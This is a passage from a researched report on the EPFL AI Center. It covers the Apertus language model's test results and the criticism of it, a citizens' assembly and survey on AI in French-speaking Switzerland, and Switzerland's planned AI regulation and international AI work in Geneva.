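| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 74.2 | 77.8 |

Apertus 1.5 is much better than its predecessor, but Llama 3.3, which has the same number of parameters and dates from December 2024, still beats it on all five tests. Even with thinking mode on, the larger Apertus model still trails OLMo, scoring 22 per cent against 79 per cent on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition. The smaller Apertus model is more competitive and follows instructions better than every other model of similar size in the comparison, including open-weight ones.

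Apertus is relatively strong at translation, especially into Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language. Bilingual reviewers rated translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, without knowing which model had produced them. The smaller Apertus model's rating rose from 52 to 77 out of 100, while the two competing models scored below 4. In October 2026 the Romansh umbrella organisation also said that Apertus had improved and that the organisation's own translation system had contributed, as persoenlich.com reported in *Lia Rumantscha*. The reviewers rated translations into two Swiss German dialects lower, at about 30, and the score for Serbian in Cyrillic script fell from 55 to 8 on an automatic test.

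The best evidence of how Apertus compares with a closed model is a small test by Liip, a Zurich digital agency that runs a chatbot for questions about the city. Liip asked the same 20 questions of a version using Apertus and a version using GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. Liip's *Apertus 1.5* reports that Apertus averaged 4.70 out of 6 and Luna 5.15. Luna did better on six questions and Apertus on two, and they tied on the rest. Luna's answers also followed the city's documents more closely.

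The test was not entirely fair to Apertus. Its version of the chatbot used a different search tool and received half as much source text, because Apertus costs Liip about four times as much per token. But Luna is OpenAI's budget option, so the gap between Apertus and the best closed models is probably much larger.

### Criticism and the developers' replies

Some users called Apertus "unusable" within weeks of its launch, according to Ibrahim. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds services on Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models. Liip had not used Apertus in client projects because it did not think the model was ready.

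Jaggi was more optimistic in an interview with the Swiss IT company ti&m. He said that open-weight models were a few months behind the best commercial ones, and fully open models a few months behind open-weight ones. This may be true of the best fully open models, but Magnolfi's estimate fits Apertus better, because Apertus 1.5 still trails an open-weight model from 2024.

The developers also argue that critics are judging Apertus by the wrong standard. Lavrovsky told Ibrahim that Apertus is a foundation for others to adapt and was never meant to rival ChatGPT. Schlag likewise said that Apertus is "not about competing with frontier models from private companies". Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, said that full openness limits the data developers can use and so affects performance.

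Openness explains only part of the gap, because OLMo is also fully open and does much better at mathematics and programming with less than half the parameters. Apertus's focus on many languages may explain some of the rest. The argument about purpose is stronger for some uses than for others. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate confidential documents on its own systems, where privacy and good Italian matter more than skill at mathematics. The argument is weaker for Lumo, where people can easily switch to a better model. Proton's Eamonn Maguire similarly said that European AI "needs to be competitive so that people actually use it".

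There is some evidence that Apertus is used beyond Ticino. By September 2026 people had downloaded it more than four million times from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The Basel news site Bajour uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts, and EPFL researchers used it as one base for a set of medical models. Deployments are better evidence of use than downloads, since many people may download a model without using it, but the number of deployments does not show how many people rely on the deployed services.

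The next version will be a new model with a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Jaggi expected it towards the end of 2026, but Lavrovsky's August roadmap lists Apertus 2.0 for the first quarter of 2027.

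## What part does the Center play in public debate and policy?

The EPFL AI Center contributes to public debate mainly by organising discussions between researchers, residents and politicians. The most ambitious was a citizens' assembly on AI in November 2025. The Center plays a much smaller part in policy. It does not appear to have taken a public position on Switzerland's planned AI rules, and it has no announced role in the international AI summit that Geneva will host in June 2027.

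### How the citizens' assembly worked

In a citizens' assembly, a group of residents selected by lot hears experts, discusses a subject and drafts proposals. The Center organised this one with the University of Geneva and shared the cost with Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, a Swiss foundation. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such processes, designed and ran the four-day event.

Recruitment began with a survey, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random from French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by sex and age, with a minimum age of 16. The organisers wrote to these people, asking them to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and say whether they would attend an assembly. Of the 734 people who replied, 177 were willing and able to come for all four days.

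The organisers then chose 40 volunteers by weighted lottery. They set targets for age, sex, education and political views, and adjusted each volunteer's chance of selection to bring the group as close as possible to all the targets. If graduates were too common among the volunteers, for example, each graduate's chance fell. When someone declined, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

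The assembly met over two weekends. On the first day Marcel Salathé explained how AI works, what data, computing power and energy it needs, and what Switzerland is doing with open models. The participants then discussed digital sovereignty and regulation with Isabelle Chappuis of the Centre party and Gerhard Andrey of the Greens, both members of the National Council, the lower house of parliament. Salathé spoke again on the second day, as did Olga Baranova of CH++, an association that promotes technical expertise in Swiss politics.

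The participants worked without using AI. By the end of the first weekend they had sorted their concerns into eight groups. They reduced these to five on the third day and drafted proposals on the fourth, editing the text together on a large screen and voting where they disagreed.

### What the survey can show

Respondents to the survey trusted universities far more than companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Fifty-seven per cent had high or very high trust in universities and research institutes, compared with 42 per cent for the Swiss authorities, 10 per cent for technology companies and about 2 per cent for social media companies.

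Seventy per cent of respondents also agreed that public authorities should strictly regulate AI development, and 90 per cent wanted AI systems always to tell users that they are dealing with a machine. Malicious uses such as hacking were the most common worry, at 81 per cent. Sixty-three per cent were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59 per cent who were worried about job losses.

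The main weakness of these figures is the response rate of about 10 per cent. If the 734 respondents were a random sample, the margin of error would be at most about 3.6 percentage points. But the Center acknowledges that the technical subject may have put off people who know little about AI, so the survey probably overstates how many residents have used an AI tool (87 per cent of respondents). People who distrust universities may also have been less willing to answer a university's survey. The gap between universities and technology companies is so wide that their ranking is probably right, but the exact percentages are much less certain.

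The Center has also published two different figures for data protection, the most popular policy priority. *AI, good servant, bad master* reports that 68 per cent of respondents rank it as the top issue, while the full report gives 36.4 per cent. Both can be correct because respondents could choose up to two priorities. The first figure is the share of respondents who chose data protection, and the second is its share of all answers. The two are consistent if respondents gave almost 1.9 answers each on average.

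The phrase "top issue" is misleading, however, because survey respondents chose two priorities without ranking them. Data protection was chosen by 68 per cent, ethical guidelines and transparency by 41 per cent, and preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI by 40 per cent.

### How representative was the assembly?

The people who volunteered for four days differed from the other respondents. The Center measured this "volunteer effect", which the weighted lot partly corrected, as the table shows. All figures are percentages, and the political ones leave out people who did not answer. The political scale runs from 0 (far left) to 10 (far right).

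| | Respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Assembly (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0 | 49.2 | 37.5 |
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3 | 26.6 | 22.5 |
| Political position 0–3 | 25.8 | 27.3 | 29.7 |
| Political position 8–10 | 11.2 | 6.8 | 8.1 |

The assembly was politically varied, but its average position of 4.95 on the political scale was slightly to the left of the respondents' average. In such a small group, a few people make a large difference. Eight of the 40 participants came from Jura, the least populous French-speaking canton, and only three participants placed themselves at 8 or above on the scale.

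The weighted lottery could correct only for characteristics that the organisers measured and had targets for, which did not include an unusual interest in AI or politics. The Center notes that the participants voted regularly. ELLIS overstates the result by calling the group "representative". The Center more accurately says that the group was as diverse and representative as practical limits allowed.

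### What the participants proposed

The participants called for a national AI strategy and a new federal office for AI and new technologies to carry it out. They also wanted legislation, a federal task force against cybercrime, and an independent audit body to check whether AI users and providers follow ethical standards.

The participants proposed taxing providers whose AI causes lasting job losses and adapting unemployment insurance to help people change careers. They also proposed creating a label for human-made work and letting authors refuse to have AI use or modify their work. To avoid an "all-AI" world, they called for more money for sports clubs, theatre and other activities that bring people together.

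The Center consistently refers to 20 proposals, but its English report lists only 19. The French version, the only wording the participants approved, also has 19. Each of the five issues was meant to have two proposals for society and two for policymakers, which would make 20, but the fifth issue has only one for society. The organisers probably used the planned total.

The participants asked for lasting funding for AI research and development, which would directly benefit the host. They named EPFL, ETH Zurich, other universities and the Apertus project as possible recipients. The Center's news article describes a federal AI office that would "secure long-term research funding". In the participants' text, however, the office and the funding are separate proposals, and the office's job is to define and carry out policy.

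### Was the Center a neutral host?

Salathé helped organise the assembly, gave its introductory talk and spoke again the next day. His first talk covered Swiss AI projects, and the participants later recommended funding one of these, Apertus, by name. Apertus was only two months old, so some participants may have first heard of it from him.

There is also good evidence that the Center did not steer the whole process. Demoscan was in charge of the method and facilitation, and the participants heard from politicians of two parties. Some of the participants' proposals, such as the tax and the audit body, would burden AI developers. In an exit survey of 39 participants, EPFL scored 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality, the facilitators 10.1, and Demoscan and the University of Geneva jointly 9.4. The last two are not fully separate, since the Geneva professor Nenad Stojanović co-founded Demoscan.

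Participants felt fairly treated, according to the neutrality scores, but they could not easily judge what the speakers had left out. The Center's summary of Salathé's first talk does not mention the risk of losing control of AI, although 63 per cent of survey respondents were worried about it. The participants' preamble calls for limits on AI systems that make decisions autonomously, but none of the numbered proposals deals specifically with controlling advanced AI. The talks may have influenced this, but participants may also have found other problems more pressing.

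Participants also reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start, a statistically significant change. This may be because they had learned more about a technology that worried them. But there was no comparison group that heard different speakers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the change came from learning about AI and how much from learning about it at an AI centre.

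The funding proposal is weak evidence that the public wants to give EPFL more money. The host's role matters less for the proposals on audits, work and copyright, where the Center had no obvious interest in the outcome.

### Has any authority responded?

No federal or cantonal authority appears to have responded publicly to the proposals. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, a web page online in September 2026, describes the report as a "compass for policymakers" but does not mention a reply, though the Center would have good reason to publicise one.

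The authorities had no duty to answer, because a university had convened the assembly without a mandate from a parliament or government. Campaigners in Geneva want a more formal arrangement. Their constitutional initiative, launched in June 2026, would require assemblies of 50 residents to report to the cantonal parliament and allow them to submit proposals to it, according to La Télé's *Genève : initiative pour des assemblées citoyennes thématiques* (2026).

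In December 2025, two months before the assembly's report came out, the federal government took note of a plan to strengthen CNAI, its existing competence network for AI, according to the Bundesrat's *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung* (2025). The plan covers the administration's own use of AI, so it is more modest than what the participants wanted, a new AI office with a strategy for the whole country.

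Salathé has suggested extending the assembly to all of Switzerland's language regions. This would make the results more relevant to federal policy, but a mandate from parliament would probably do more to ensure a reply.

### The planned AI rules

Switzerland has no general AI law. In November 2023 the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, commissioned a review of its options. The Federal Office of Justice wrote a legal analysis for the review, which BAKOM, the Federal Office of Communications, published on its website. The analysis found that existing Swiss law already applies fully to AI but would need changes to meet new challenges. BFH, the Bern University of Applied Sciences, summarises the three options in the review:

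- **Existing laws only.** Each federal office would amend the laws in its own field, with no general rules on the safety or approval of AI.
- **The Council of Europe convention.** Switzerland would ratify this treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A minimal version would place heavier duties on the state than on private companies.
- **The convention and EU-style rules.** Switzerland would also follow the EU's AI Act, which sets stricter requirements for riskier uses. This could make it easier for Swiss companies to sell in the EU, but would mean far more regulation.

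The Federal Council decided on its approach in February 2025 and signed the convention on 27 March, according to Kellerhals Carrard's *Künstliche Intelligenz*. It chose the second option. Most changes will apply to particular sectors, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection. The convention mainly concerns public bodies.

The government planned to finish a draft for public consultation by the end of 2026, but does not appear to have published one by early December. On 28 October it was still preparing binding measures, with guidelines and voluntary commitments to accompany them, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). It also planned an inventory of where public authorities use AI and what risks this creates.

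This approach matches the survey's emphasis on data protection but is probably lighter than the strict regulation 70 per cent of respondents wanted. An independent body that audits private AI providers would go well beyond a minimal version of the convention.

No published consultation replies, parliamentary testimony or position papers on the planned rules clearly come from the Center or its two founding professors. This is not yet strong evidence of a lack of interest, because the formal consultation does not seem to have opened. The Federal Office of Justice held a preparatory workshop on 27 October 2025 (Bundesamt für Justiz, *Partizipative Arbeitstagung zur Umsetzung der KI-Konvention des Europarats*, 2025), but it is unclear whether anyone from the Center attended. The Center's clearest contact with the officials involved is the AMLD panel with Thomas Schneider in February 2025.

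Parliament may offer the Center another opening. Nearly 30 members from both chambers have formed a group on AI that planned to start work in the 2026 winter session, according to ICTjournal's *Un nouveau groupe parlementaire veut renforcer la place suisse de l’IA* (2026). The group wants both good conditions for innovation and responsible use of AI.

### Who should control the infrastructure?

The assembly called for lasting research funding but did not specify what to spend it on. Lausanne Cités' *Comment l’EPFL imagine l’intelligence artificielle de demain* (2026) reports that EPFL researchers are pushing the Swiss authorities towards AI infrastructure entirely under national control.

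The article gives little support for this claim, because it does not name any of the researchers or describe a specific proposal. The argument for national control comes from Peter Ils, co-founder of Edwatec, an optical-amplifier start-up from the EPFL campus. Ils says that a country's autonomy in protecting its own data is crucial, and that a model such as Apertus helps with this. Neither he nor the article's other interviewee, who runs a national start-up competition, speaks for EPFL or the Center.

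Sabine Süsstrunk is dean of EPFL's School of Computer and Communication Sciences and president of the Swiss Science Council, which advises the Federal Council on research and education. In ICTjournal's *Sabine Süsstrunk, Conseil suisse de la science et EPFL* (2026), she describes the Science Council's work on AI infrastructure and says that Switzerland's resources are too fragmented. She argues that when each institution builds its own system, the country pays for duplicates while budgets are tight and computing is becoming more expensive.

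Süsstrunk distinguishes research on AI from research that uses AI. People who develop new models may need a machine as large as Alps. Most other researchers can start with something smaller, but they need access to it even if their own university has no large system. A project that begins on a local computer in Geneva should be able to move to Alps without the team rewriting its software. Süsstrunk also wants a simpler point of access and more specialists who can turn a research question, such as a historian's, into a computing task.

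Süsstrunk wants public systems to stay open enough to work with private cloud providers, because companies often use them when turning research into products. She also counts international partnerships among the sources of very large computing capacity, so she is not calling for complete national control. Her criticism is relevant to the Center's work because the Swiss AI Initiative gives researchers time on Alps but does not by itself connect Alps to the smaller systems. She was not speaking for the Center, which does not appear to have taken a side.

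### International work in Geneva

The Center's clearest international programme is the Geneva AI Initiative, which it runs with the Swiss Data Science Center to help non-governmental and international organisations based in Geneva use AI. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Geneva AI Initiative* (2025), participants start with a four-day course on the fundamentals of AI, the first of three steps meant to take them "from learning to action". Applications for the 2025–2026 round closed on 7 November 2025. It is unclear how many organisations took part or whether any now use a tool from the programme.

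The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN) is a separate and more diplomatic project. The Swiss foreign ministry, EPFL, ETH Zurich and other partners launched it at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2024, according to EPFL's *AI in the fight against global inequality* (2024). It aims to give researchers around the world access to computing power, data and expertise for work on problems such as climate change, health and inequality.

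The foreign ministry's digitalisation division leads ICAIN, and EPFL as a whole, rather than the Center, is a founding member, according to the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access*. ICAIN is easy to mistake for the Center's own work because ELLIS lists it among the activities of its Lausanne unit, which the Center hosts. The Center had opened only about two months before ICAIN's launch.

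The Geneva AI Summit in June 2027 will be a much larger event, bringing together governments, international organisations, researchers, companies and civil society under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Federal Council expects to spend nearly CHF 6 million on organising it and has put Fabiola Gianotti, former head of the physics laboratory CERN, in charge, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

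Swiss politicians disagree about how far the summit should go on AI risks. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, said in July 2026 that international AI governance is a good thing if it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026) reported that in October, National Councillors from every parliamentary group called for the summit to focus on global AI risks. A month later the Federal Council opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, although it shared part of the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026).

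The Center does not appear to have joined this argument. The government wants the summit to showcase Swiss science, so it may yet invite EPFL researchers to contribute, but so far it has named only Gianotti and the federal departments as organisers.
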